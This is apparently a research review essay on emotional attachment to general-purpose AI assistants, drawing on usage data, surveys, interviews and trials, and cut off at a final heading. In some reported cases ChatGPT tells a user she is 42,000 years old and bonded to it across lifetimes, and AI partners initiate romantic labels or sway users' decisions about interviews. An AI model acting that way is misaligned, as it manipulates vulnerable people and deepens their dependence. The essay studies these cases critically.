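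The sample could not show whether a few people accounted for most of the emotional conversations, as they did among ChatGPT's heavy voice users. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports an average of at most 1.15 conversations per user in any emotional category. Even a person who talked to Claude about their loneliness every night would usually have appeared in the sample once or not at all. The appendix also reports that the automatic labels and human raters agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. That is respectable, but errors at that rate could substantially distort the estimate for a category as rare as companionship.

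A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026 were requests for personal guidance, twice the company's earlier figure. This doesn't mean that emotional use had doubled, because the new category covered any question about what users should do in their own lives, including health (27% of the requests) and money (11%). The company also filtered the sample for unique users, so a person with 200 conversations counted no more than a person with one.

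### How often attachment shows in conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring bonds in *Who's in Charge?*, a study mainly about how conversations with AI can distort people's beliefs, values and actions. They measured attachment because they expected it to make such distortion more likely, and the two did tend to occur together. They rated attachment on a four-step scale in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic published the approximate rates.

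| Level | What the conversation shows | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user treats the AI as a means of getting tasks done | Nearly all |
| Mild | The user enjoys the AI and has pleasant routines with it, but their self-worth does not depend on it | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The AI takes the place of a human relationship ("you understand me better than anyone") | 1 in 450 to 500 |
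| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with the AI ("I don't know who I am without you") | 1 in 1,200 |

Moderate and severe attachment together came to 4,150 conversations, or about 1 in 360.

A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. The small model wrongly removed just over 10% of the relevant conversations. The larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-step scale. Mild attachment is about three times as common as moderate attachment, so if the model rated one in ten mild conversations as moderate, those errors would make up about a third of the moderate total.

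The ratings also depend on what a person happens to say in one conversation. Someone deeply attached to Claude who just asks it for a lentil soup recipe would be rated "none" for that conversation.

In the moderate and severe conversations, users most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist. Romantic partner was also common, followed by friend and adviser, while fewer people treated it as family or a spiritual companion. It makes sense that people often use an assistant as a therapist, since they can go from asking it for advice to relying on it without deciding to start a relationship.

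Sharma and colleagues found that the vast majority of attachment was to the AI itself, and a smaller share was to characters that users had invented. But some partners could reasonably be classed as either. In one group of severe cases, users had given the AI a name, an anniversary and a shared history, and kept files so that they could restore its identity in a new conversation. More than half said explicitly that the relationship was real and not role-play. The proportions are also rough, because the researchers had a model classify 65 summaries of groups of conversations.

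It is harder to say whether attachment is becoming more common. The team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Over that year, a growing share showed moderate or severe signs of attachment, dependency, vulnerability or treating the AI as an authority. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, and emotional conversations become a larger share of those rated.

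### How a small share becomes a million people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put it at 0.15% of the people active in a given week and 0.03% of messages. The company's main concern was attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. The calculation is then simple:

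800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

Signs of attachment appear in 0.03% of ChatGPT messages and among 0.15% of users. Assuming OpenAI applied the same definition to both, about one in five messages from the users concerned shows attachment if they send an average number of messages, or about one in ten if they send twice as many as other people. Either way, most of their messages show no signs of attachment.

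The 1.2 million may include many people who aren't attached. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 800,000 of the 800 million users are attached and a detector finds 80% of them, it correctly flags 640,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of the other 799 million, that adds about 560,000. The total is again 1.2 million, or 0.15% of users, but nearly half of the people flagged aren't attached, and the detector has missed 160,000 who are. These error rates are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own, but they show why the company warned that its estimates could change materially.

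Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 1 in 1,200, about 83,000 conversations a day would show severe attachment. But the rate comes from conversations with Claude, and the researchers expect it to differ for other assistants, which behave differently and attract different people.

### What people say in surveys

Surveys give much higher numbers. In one by Kirk and colleagues, a third of UK adults said they had sought companionship or support from AI in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

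The 68% figure for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT must be a share of the adults who had sought companionship or support from AI, because only 33% of all the adults had done so. That would mean about 22% of UK adults had used a general-purpose system for these purposes. If the 5% figure for companion products has the same base, fewer than 2% had used one. The sample matched the UK census, but everyone in it had agreed to talk to an AI for a month, which people who dislike AI are less likely to do.

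A US poll by The Washington Post and Elon University found that 27% of respondents turned to chatbots with personal, emotional or social questions, according to the Korean news report *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026). About half of these people said that talking to the AI made them feel better when they were stressed or angry, and a few called it a friend or companion. The proportions were similar across race, gender and education level. YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults for the poll in May 2026, then chose a sample of 1,000 regular AI users. The news report presents the 27% as a finding about adults in general but does not make clear which of the two groups it refers to. If it refers to the regular users, the share of all adults would be lower.

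김 also reports the highest figure. In a survey of 1,110 young South Korean job seekers by the recruitment service Catch, 70% said they had confided a worry or private feelings to generative AI. When asked whom they turned to first with a problem, 31% named friends, 26% AI, 18% family and 13% romantic partners. Job seekers in their twenties are not typical of the country, and many of their worries were presumably about finding work, which an assistant can help with directly.

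### Why the figures disagree

The survey figures and the company figures can both be right. Imagine 1,000 people who each have 300 conversations with an assistant in a year. Of these people, 325 talk to it about something painful three times, and another five do so 100 times each. The rest never do. There are several ways to describe this group:

- In a survey about the past year, 330 people, or 33%, would say that they had used the assistant for emotional support.
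- In the company's records, 1,475 of 300,000 conversations, or about 0.5%, would be emotional.
- In a typical week, about 24 people, or 2.4%, would have an emotional conversation.
- The five frequent users, 0.5% of the group, would account for a third of all the emotional conversations.

A survey answer of "yes" counts someone who tried it once the same as someone who does it every night. Conversation shares can understate emotional use, because every request for a formula or an email lowers the emotional share. If the 1,000 people doubled their office work with the assistant, the emotional share of conversations would roughly halve, even if nobody's feelings had changed.

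Self-reports and conversation records are also prone to different errors. People may be too embarrassed to admit in a survey that they confide in software, or may report doing so because they once asked it how it was feeling. A classifier can count "I love you" as affection when the user is only thankful for a bug fix. It will also miss a programmer who has never told the assistant anything personal but would be sad to lose it.

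On this evidence, using an assistant for some kind of emotional support is common, but attachment strong enough to show in the text probably affects fewer than 1% of users in a given week. The share of users with a milder fondness for their assistant could be almost anywhere between the two.

### Attachment style, loneliness and heavy use

People bring habits from their other relationships to an assistant. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 with a standard 12-item questionnaire that scores anxiety (needing reassurance) and avoidance (disliking closeness). Yang and Oshio had measured the same two tendencies towards AI, but this questionnaire asks about romantic partners, so the study could test whether a style from human relationships carries over to a tool.

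In the survey, more anxious people found it easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people, felt more relief after doing so and felt better understood by it. Anxiety had a moderate correlation (0.40) with these answers combined. Anxious people also trusted ChatGPT's information more, and avoidant people trusted it less. Avoidance made no difference to emotional engagement, although a listener who asks nothing of them might be expected to appeal to avoidant people.

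Anxious users trusted ChatGPT more and reported changing more because of it, but they were not significantly more worried about relying on it too much. Wang and colleagues therefore consider them a vulnerable group.

The researchers also collected chat histories and obtained 105 that were long enough and mainly in English. From these they analysed 19,930 messages, all shorter than 20 words to exclude pasted homework and code. More anxious people used more emotional words and more words such as "I" and "my". The correlations were around 0.3, too weak to identify an anxious person reliably from their messages. Anxiety had almost no connection with how many messages someone sent to ChatGPT.

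The team read 100 messages from highly anxious users and 100 from highly avoidant ones. Most were technical questions or homework, which made up 59% of the anxious group's messages and 77% of the avoidant group's. Self-expression made up 13% and 7%, but this broad category included both an anxious user's "Can you please love me?" and an avoidant user's question about what they would look like as a cartoon character. Each group's messages came from only ten people, so a few individuals could account for the difference.

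The study is small and cannot establish causation. Anxious people may be drawn to an assistant that always answers, or they may just agree more readily with statements about feelings, whether about a partner or ChatGPT.

Loneliness is another common explanation. One theory holds that people who lack company are quicker to see human qualities in nonhuman things. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites research in which lonelier people felt more emotionally connected to chatbots and trusted them more. Phang and colleagues report that in the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional signals in their conversations with ChatGPT. But people who depend on an assistant are not necessarily alone. Sharma and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe dependency involved people whose other support had collapsed.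 Most involved people who had some support with gaps, such as a family they felt would not be helpful.

In the UK survey, Kirk and colleagues also found that heavy AI users were 11 times more likely to have sought companionship or support from AI. Part of this link is to be expected, because someone who talks to an AI all day has more chances to mention a bad mood, and someone who confides in it will use it more as a result. Younger people were also more likely to have sought companionship or support. The odds fell by about 2% for each year of age, so the odds for a 60-year-old were less than half those for a 20-year-old.

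### Personal traits in context

A person's traits cannot explain why they confide in one assistant and not another. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, the psychologists Richard Fabes, Carol Lynn Martin and Philip Costanzo try to organize the various influences. They adapt Urie Bronfenbrenner's theory of human development, which places a person within nested surroundings, from their closest relationships to the wider culture.

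At the centre they put the user and the assistant together, because each adapts to the other. An assistant that stores what it learns about Marta will behave differently in their 500th conversation than in their tenth, partly because of what she has told it. Around this centre are five layers:

- The microsystem is the immediate setting, such as voice or text, phone or computer, and what she wants from the conversation.
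- The mesosystem connects the different parts of her life, for example when she begins using at home an assistant she first used at work.
- The exosystem consists of decisions that other people make and she may never see, such as prices, content rules and changes to the model.
- The macrosystem is the culture around her, including whether the people she knows regard AI as a marvel or a threat.
- The chronosystem is time: how long and how intensively she has used the assistant, and any incidents that raised or damaged her trust.

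The framework helps explain why a rate from one product may not apply to another. Claude's low share of romantic role-play partly reflects a company rule, which belongs to the exosystem, so the low share is weak evidence of what users would do without the rule. But the framework lists influences without weighting them. Almost any difference between two users would fit somewhere in it, so it is hard to imagine a result that would prove it wrong.

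It is more useful for finding gaps in the research. The studies of ChatGPT and Claude have data on users' traits, voice and text, and amount of use, but almost nothing on the mesosystem, which may matter more for an assistant than for a companion product. None of them measured whether people who spend the working day with an assistant are more likely to confide in it in the evening than people who first used it at home.

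## How users describe the move from task to bond

Usage records and surveys can show how many people feel close to an assistant but rarely how that closeness developed, so researchers have interviewed people with such bonds and read their posts in online forums. These accounts usually begin with a practical request. The user then mentions something personal, gets a reply that means a lot to them, and keeps coming back until it becomes a habit. Some users later name the assistant, and some declare a relationship with it.

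### From dog food to a declaration of love

In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts whom she calls Vera. Vera started using AI in 2023 for small jobs, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food or writing a little poem. She found Claude personable and intuitive. In November 2025 she and Claude, by then customised as a 38-year-old woodworking enthusiast called Theodore, declared their love for each other. Vera says she never set out to have an AI companion and that it "just kind of happened".

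The attachment may have begun by accident, but Vera had many reasons to want company. She is unemployed and has an autoimmune disorder, her husband works a lot, and her friends and family live in another country. As she sees it, the alternatives to the chatbot are talking to herself or to the dogs. The later steps were also less accidental than the first, since Claude has no age or hobby by default.

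Tait also sent questions for Teddy, which Vera pasted into the chat. According to the answers, the relationship had improved Vera's self-esteem. This adds little to Vera's own testimony, because Claude was writing in character and its information about her life came mainly from her.

### From request to relationship

Other people also began with ordinary requests. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people with AI partners, mostly on general-purpose assistants. None had originally intended a romance. Three began with work, such as job applications, and four with creative tasks such as writing and role-play. Two remembered the early replies as neutral or politely "assistant-like".

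*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, CHI 2026) reports interviews with 17 people. Judging by the products they named, six had used only general-purpose assistants for their relationships, seven only companion or role-play products, and four both. Only one had set out to date an AI. Six began with playful or practical exchanges, but at least one of them was trying out companion products, so the six can't all be counted as assistant users.

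The two clearest examples of a task turning into a romance involved ChatGPT. A woman who worked in sales asked it for workout advice and ended up talking about her unhappy marriage. She later ordered custom rings and held a wedding ceremony with her AI partner. She avoids wearing the rings when her husband is at home. Her romance with the AI had lasted three months at most when she took part in the study, whereas Vera took about two years to go from discussing dog food to a declaration of love. The second example is a woman who wanted information for a legal case. She says ChatGPT began to behave differently towards her and to share "more emotional things".

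Small gestures of care often mattered more to people than grand ones. One woman, who had used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, told her AI partner about a nightmare. She was touched when it suggested that she buy a night light and message it before going to sleep. The suggestion also gave her a reason to come back every night.

Names and declarations of a relationship come later, and users often remember the AI initiating them. Many participants in Lee and colleagues' study said that their AI partner had chosen its own name, sometimes after trying several. Four interviewees said the relationship began when the AI suddenly called them "wife" or "husband", or called itself their boyfriend.

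OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes Micky Small, who used ChatGPT to outline screenplays for a master's degree. In spring 2025, while she was doing her usual writing, ChatGPT told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes". She thought this was crazy, but ChatGPT continued, adding that she was 42,000 years old, and she gradually found the messages compelling.

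These people may well remember correctly who first said what, but a language model is much more likely to use the word "wife" after weeks of confidences and pet names than on the first day. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees thought their AI partner flirted because it was mirroring them. Researchers would need the complete chat records to find out whether the user or the assistant changed tone first, and these studies rely mostly on what people remember.

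### How often the relationship was an accident

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many relationships with AI began by accident. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum that then had more than 27,000 members. Software first grouped the posts by similarity of meaning, which produced six themes, including pictures of couples, introductions of new partners and advice about ChatGPT. A language model then classified each post by 19 attributes, including which product the writer used and how the relationship had started.

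Only 16.7% of the posts, or about 250, gave an origin.

| How the relationship began | Share of all posts | Share of posts that gave an origin |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentionally | 10.2% | 61% |
| Of these, through practical use | 6.6% | 40% |
| Intentionally | 6.5% | 39% |
| Of these, by looking for a relationship | 2.3% | 14% |

Nearly four in ten of the posts that described an origin reported a deliberate start, so Pataranutaporn and colleagues' claim that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally" is too strong. But some of the people who started deliberately wanted relief from loneliness or therapeutic support. Practical use was almost three times as common a starting point as a search for a relationship.

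The classification is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated it with a second model, the two models agreed only moderately. If the first model mislabeled just 28 deliberate beginnings as accidental, the two groups are actually the same size.

Forum members also have a reason to describe their relationships as accidents. In their introductions, they repeatedly stress that they were not looking for an AI partner. One had only opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, then began adding emoji, "please" and "thank you", then endearments, and finally the name Edgar Bloom. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think such stories let members present themselves as rational people who happened to find love. Members who expect strangers to call them desperate may well leave out that they were lonely when they signed up.

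ChatGPT or OpenAI was identified as the writer's platform in 36.7% of the posts, compared with 3.5% for Claude, 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Replika's users have their own forum, so these figures don't show that companion products produce fewer relationships. The UK survey by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence that people who use AI for company mostly use general-purpose systems.

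Young adults more often describe a need that led them to AI. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Most used companion products, but six used general-purpose systems. The participants had turned to AI because of loneliness, exam stress or a wish to act out a fantasy, and some had seen it recommended on social media. One ChatGPT user said that his mother was emotionally abusive and his stepfather reserved, and that he could not tell his friends about some family matters. Another had used ChatGPT to create a goddess who could do anything.

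These accounts are compatible with the accidental ones, since "unintentional" describes why people opened the assistant. Someone who wants help with a letter may also badly need a friend. None of Lee and colleagues' 13 interviewees had planned a romance, but six said that AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not.

### Confiding without romance

Romance is the most visible kind of bond, but people can also come to rely on an assistant without calling it a partner. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 US adults who used chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. They recruited through flyers, TikTok, and professional and community networks. Users of purpose-built chatbots were also eligible, but every participant used general-purpose assistants. All 18 gave interviews, and eight also kept diaries for four weeks.

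Most participants had started with work or school assignments, planning or looking things up, and drifted into personal matters without noticing. One could not remember how it had begun, and only realised what was happening when they wondered "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" In the diaries, sessions lasted from 15 minutes to four hours, and some participants kept the chatbot open while they cooked or worked.

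One participant had a romantic relationship with a character he had built. Several others gave the chatbot a name or a gendered pronoun but felt they had to explain that they knew it was artificial. A remote worker called Claude a "pseudo friend". For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in their other support, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable.

This finding supports Shi and colleagues' argument that people find emotional support by accident, and it comes from people who were not recruited from a romance forum. But everyone in the study already used a chatbot for support, so the study cannot show what proportion of people who use a chatbot for homework end up confiding in it.

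In *When Users Turn to AI for Mental Health Support*, a paper from the information-systems conference PACIS, Müller and Eckhardt (2026) analysed Reddit comments about using general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for such support. They found that bonds depend on conversations that feel safe, empathetic and close, and that these feelings let users confide in the chatbot. In some ways the bond resembles a therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between a therapist and a client.

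Müller and Eckhardt found two main differences between users' bonds with chatbots and the alliance between therapist and client. First, the user controls the conversation. A chatbot user can close the window or ask for a kinder answer, whereas a therapist can return to a subject the client would rather avoid. Second, users idealise the chatbot, crediting it with qualities they would not expect of a person.

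Müller and Eckhardt describe closeness as enabling disclosure, whereas social penetration theory holds that disclosure leads to closeness. Comments that people write after they have become close cannot show which came first.

### What users credit

When people are asked why they feel close to an AI, they mostly describe how it treats them. Constant availability comes up often, and it appeared in 11.9% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed. One DeepSeek user told Chen and Hiniker that she no longer had the anxiety of waiting for a reply that she had with busy friends in other cities.

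People also value not being judged, which five of Lee and colleagues' 13 interviewees mentioned. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study felt judged by real people even when those people weren't judging. Others worried about wearing out their friends, so they took their complaints to an AI, which could not get tired of listening.

Patience and an even tone matter for similar reasons. A Claude user with depression and anxiety said that her AI partner "never gets tired of trying to understand me". In *She's Like a Person but Better*, heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika also valued the AI's constant tolerance. One forum member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to people was exhausting because their brain was always looking for an insult. They could enjoy talking to the AI without expecting the conversation to go badly.

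These are people's own theories about what caused their feelings, and each person has experienced only one version of events. Vera cannot know whether she would have fallen for a Claude that was equally patient but more formal. Availability may be necessary for a bond, but it cannot explain why one user becomes attached and another doesn't, since the assistant is equally available to both.

Users also talk about memory, which came up in 13.1% of the forum posts. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people said that improvements such as larger memory limits had deepened their relationships. Some interviewees kept long documents about their shared history to preserve continuity. Not everyone wants to be remembered, though. One user of companion products told Ma and colleagues that it would be scary if his AI partner suddenly used his real name.

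Some users describe their AI forgetting what they had told it. The ChatGPT user with the abusive mother used to tell his AI partner almost everything. After one argument with his mother, he didn't bother, because he would have had to explain the whole background again. This suggests that forgetting can weaken a bond. But he was already close to the AI when it forgot, so his experience does not show that memory created the closeness.

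### Who is missing from these accounts

People with happy AI relationships have more reason to join a forum or answer a researcher's advertisement. The forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied exists to support relationships with AI, and its top-ranked posts are the ones members liked. Members who lost interest or came to regret the relationship may have left. Lee and colleagues analysed posts from the same forum and recruited partly through it, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it seems.

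In the study by Ma and colleagues, the AI partners influenced who took part. Some people asked their partner whether to give an interview, and several then declined. Two of the 17 participants said their partner had encouraged them to take part.

Not every post in such forums is about a bond. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities. Only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured the language of relationships and attachment. Two thirds of the posts about people's own bots contained emotional language, compared with 15% of those about bots in general. A researcher who counts every post as evidence of a relationship will therefore overestimate how much of the material is about bonds.

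Another problem is that users' later feelings can change how they remember early exchanges. Someone who has exchanged vows with an assistant may remember an early joke as the first sign of love, though they would have forgotten it if they had stopped using the assistant. Chen and Hiniker asked participants for screenshots of key moments, which is better than relying on memory alone, but the participants chose those moments knowing how the relationship had turned out.

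The largest group missing from these stories is people who made the same requests and formed no bond. Even if all 27,000 forum members had started with a practical question to ChatGPT, they would amount to about one in 30,000 of its more than 800 million weekly users. Many people with bonds never join a forum, so the true proportion is higher, but the stories cannot show by how much. To find out how often a practical request leads to a bond, researchers would have to follow people from their first day with an assistant, including those who only ever make practical requests.

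## Trials of ordinary chatbot use

Three teams have studied how ordinary chatbot use affects people, including those who feel nothing for an assistant. Two asked participants to talk to a chatbot daily for about a month, and the third paid regular users to stop.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The largest of these studies is the four-week trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or roughly 11 per person per day.

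The team varied the mode (typing, speaking to a neutral voice, or speaking to a more expressive "engaging" voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal, or open-ended, where participants could talk about whatever they liked). Combining the three modes with the three conversation types gives nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers could also compare larger groups, because about 327 people used each mode and about 327 had each type of conversation.

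At the end, the team looked at four outcomes: loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Phang and colleagues, who also reported on the trial, defined emotional well-being narrowly as these four outcomes. None of them directly measures fondness for ChatGPT, though emotional dependence comes closest.

Fang and colleagues have published two versions of their results, which differ in an important way. In March 2025, they reported that personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than open-ended ones. In the non-personal group, dependence rose more steeply with daily use. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot, especially with the neutral voice.

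In October 2025, the team revised the paper, which now reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. These results replace the March findings on topic and voice, including the surprising finding that impersonal conversations make heavy users more dependent than personal ones do. That finding had already spread, partly through a joint summary. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* stated that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy usage".

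### How the finding about impersonal conversations arose

The March finding is worth taking apart, because people still cite it and because the same mistake is easy to make with other studies of chatbots. The team predicted each person's final score from their starting score, their group and their daily minutes of use. In simplified form, with only two groups, the calculation looks like this:

final score = a + b × starting score + c × group + d × minutes + e × (group × minutes)

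The variable "group" is 1 for someone who had non-personal conversations and 0 for someone who had open-ended ones. With each extra daily minute, the final dependence score rises by d in the open-ended group and by d + e in the non-personal group. If d were 0.02 and e were 0.01 (invented numbers), fifteen extra minutes a day would go with a score 0.30 points higher in the open-ended group and 0.45 points higher in the non-personal group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The March claim about heavy users was that e is above zero.

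The actual coefficients were small. The largest of this kind in the March analysis was 0.05, for contact with real people, which declined less steeply with use in the non-personal group. The coefficients for dependence and problematic use were about the same size or smaller. If it is standardised, a coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, which would account for a quarter of 1% of the differences between people. If dependence scores typically varied by half a point around the average, someone whose use was one standard deviation heavier would score an extra 0.025 points for being in the non-personal group, which is too little to notice in oneself or a friend.

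Starting scores mattered far more. For loneliness, the coefficient on the starting score was 0.877, so when people began lonelier than average, most of that gap remained after four weeks of using ChatGPT.

A bigger problem than size is that participants were randomly assigned to a group but chose how long to chat. Randomisation makes the non-personal and open-ended groups similar overall at the start, but the heavy users in each may still differ. Someone told to discuss an impersonal topic has little reason to continue past the required five minutes unless they are bored, isolated or already fond of chatbots. Someone free to choose the topic might chat for 20 minutes to plan a holiday. Dependence would then rise more steeply with use in the non-personal group even if the topic had no effect on anyone.

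Chance is another possible explanation. Two modes can be compared with text, and two types of topic with open-ended conversation. Across four outcomes, these comparisons give 16 tests, and letting each effect vary with minutes of use adds another 16. Even if nothing in the trial had any effect, one or two of the 32 tests would be expected to pass the usual threshold for significance. The finding also conflicts with the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, which assigned emotional topics at random.

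### How much the null result can rule out

The revised result is good evidence against large effects of topic or voice over a month of light use, but weaker evidence against small ones. A simple comparison of two groups of 327 people will often miss a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation, although adjusting for starting scores makes the comparison more sensitive.

Participants also used the chatbot very little, averaging 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required five. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. People who talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day because a study pays them to probably have very little in common with the heavy voice users in OpenAI's own records.

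In OpenAI's records, signs of emotion appeared several times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But when the trial randomly assigned people to speak or type, their outcomes did not differ significantly, and a more expressive voice made no significant difference either. The simplest explanation is that people choose voice when they already want company. However, the records covered what people said, while the trial measured how they were after a month, so voice might still draw out more feeling during a conversation without leaving people lonelier or more dependent.

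The non-personal group is the most relevant to how people become attached to tools, but it is slightly disappointing because discussing an assigned topic for five minutes differs from getting work done. These participants had no angry manager to answer or late figures to explain, so the trial removed much of what might lead a real user to start confiding in the assistant during a task.

Heavier use was linked to worse outcomes in every condition. Use may cause harm, but other events could also explain the link. A person whose relationship breaks down in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth and may well have talked to ChatGPT more in between. Controlling for loneliness on the first day does not remove this problem, because the breakup had not happened yet. MIT Media Lab also reported worse effects among people with a stronger tendency towards attachment in relationships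 and those who saw the AI as a friend that could fit into their personal life, but acknowledged that the design could not establish causation for such factors. To find out whether more use causes dependence, researchers would have to assign participants different amounts of time with the chatbot.

### Whom people would rather talk to

The team had also asked participants, at the start and after 28 days, whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Shi and colleagues later analysed the answers. Participants preferred humans at the start, and by the end the groups' preferences had shifted by different amounts.

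| Type of conversation | Preference for AI | Preference for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Up 11.6% | Down 10.3% |
| Open-ended | Up 9.5% | Down 5.4% |
| Non-personal | Almost no change | Almost no change |

This is the trial's most interesting result, and it is better supported than the March claim about heavy users. Random assignment determined who had personal conversations, so the season and the experience of being in a study can't easily explain why one group changed and another did not. The model was GPT-4o, with no instruction to provide emotional support.

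Shi and colleagues report the change within each group but no statistical test of the difference between groups. They also don't explain whether 11.6% means percentage points or a rise relative to the starting score, which could be much smaller than it sounds. If people had rated their willingness to confide in AI at an average of 2 out of 5, for example, a relative rise of 11.6% would take them to 2.23. Participants also only reported what they would prefer, and the researchers didn't check whether they called their friends less.

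In the open-ended group, which is the closest to everyday use, people warmed to AI nearly twice as much as they cooled towards humans. So part of the shift looks like people finding an additional place to take their problems, with less loss to friends and family than the figures for the personal group suggest.

Shi and colleagues use the result to support their argument that people stumble into emotional support through routine tasks and then come to prefer it. The result supports the claim about preference better than the claim about how people get there. The researchers told the personal group to discuss personal matters, so those participants did not stumble into emotional support. The participants whose conversations most resembled routine, impersonal use hardly changed their minds. If such conversations regularly became emotional and changed people's minds, this group should have shown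 some of that change. However, an assigned topic leaves less room for drift than a real email to a manager does.

The trial also ended on day 28, too early to show whether the preference lasts, as path dependence requires, or fades once people return to their usual habits.

### Why preference can move when dependence does not

Personal conversations made people more inclined to take personal matters to an AI. But in the March analysis, these conversations were associated with lower dependence than open-ended ones, and in the revised analysis, the topic had no significant effect on dependence.

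However, one question is about preference and the other is about emotional dependence. A preference can change because someone has learned something. Marta, the accounts clerk, might have assumed that software would be useless in a quarrel with her manager. If she then found it useful for a month, she would sensibly say that she'd take the next quarrel to the assistant. Emotional dependence requires more than preference. People can prefer one café to another for years without being upset when it closes for a week. To be dependent, Marta would have to feel that she needs the assistant and be distressed without it.

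The reverse can also happen. A man who uses an assistant all day for code and never tells it anything personal may feel real alarm during an outage, and a questionnaire about needing the chatbot could detect that. He still might not want to discuss his marriage with it. Such practical reliance is one possible explanation for the March pattern among heavy users in the non-personal group, but that pattern did not hold up as an effect of the assigned conditions and may not be real.

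The average dependence score was also near the bottom of the scale, so scores had little room to fall, and they were slow to rise. A month may be too short for people to become dependent, even if it is long enough to change their opinions. This would fit how slowly attachments between people form.

### Five weeks of asking for closeness

A smaller study by a mostly Microsoft team, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), found a large rise in attachment. The team followed 149 people for five weeks in July and August 2024. They asked 60 to use AI and the internet as usual. The other 89 each received an account with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi (a chatbot with a more personal manner) and used it for typed social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day.

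Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel attached to" the AI on a five-point scale. The researchers subtracted the percentage change in the group that carried on as usual from that in the active group. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the summer holidays or a week of news about AI. By this measure, attachment rose by 33 percentage points, the AI's perceived empathy by about 26, and the wish to use AI for entertainment by about 23.

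A rise of 33 points is a change relative to where people started, so low starting scores make it look big. It does not mean that a third of the participants became attached. Someone who began at 2, "disagree", and rose by a third would end at about 2.7, still short of "neutral". A move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" would count as a rise of 100%.

The instructions are a more serious problem. The active group could choose among five kinds of conversation, such as talking through stress at work or getting help with an awkward social situation. One of the five was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI. Asking people to attempt this for five weeks, and asking them every week whether they feel attached, encourages them to say yes. Some of those who said yes will have felt attached, but others will have been reporting that they had done what the researchers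 wanted.

The two groups also answered slightly different questions. Active users rated the chatbot they had been given, while the others rated AI in general, and it is easier to feel attached to a specific product like Copilot than to AI in general. The researchers balanced the groups by gender, previous AI use and self-reported mental health conditions, and recruited many lonely people, hoping to see a larger effect. About a quarter of the participants dropped out. If those who disliked confiding in a chatbot left the active group early, the ones who stayed would look more attached.

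The study therefore shows that ordinary assistants can produce reported attachment within weeks in people who deliberately use them for emotional conversation. It was also the only one of the two month-long studies with a group that carried on as normal. Fang and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot, so if talking to ChatGPT about any topic makes people somewhat fonder of it, attachment would have risen in all nine groups, and comparing them would not have detected this effect.

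Chandra and colleagues found that, by the end of their study, active users were more comfortable turning to AI for personal help, stress, social support and health worries. People assigned to personal conversations with ChatGPT showed a similar shift in preference. Both groups had by then spent weeks practising with AI.

### Two weeks without an assistant

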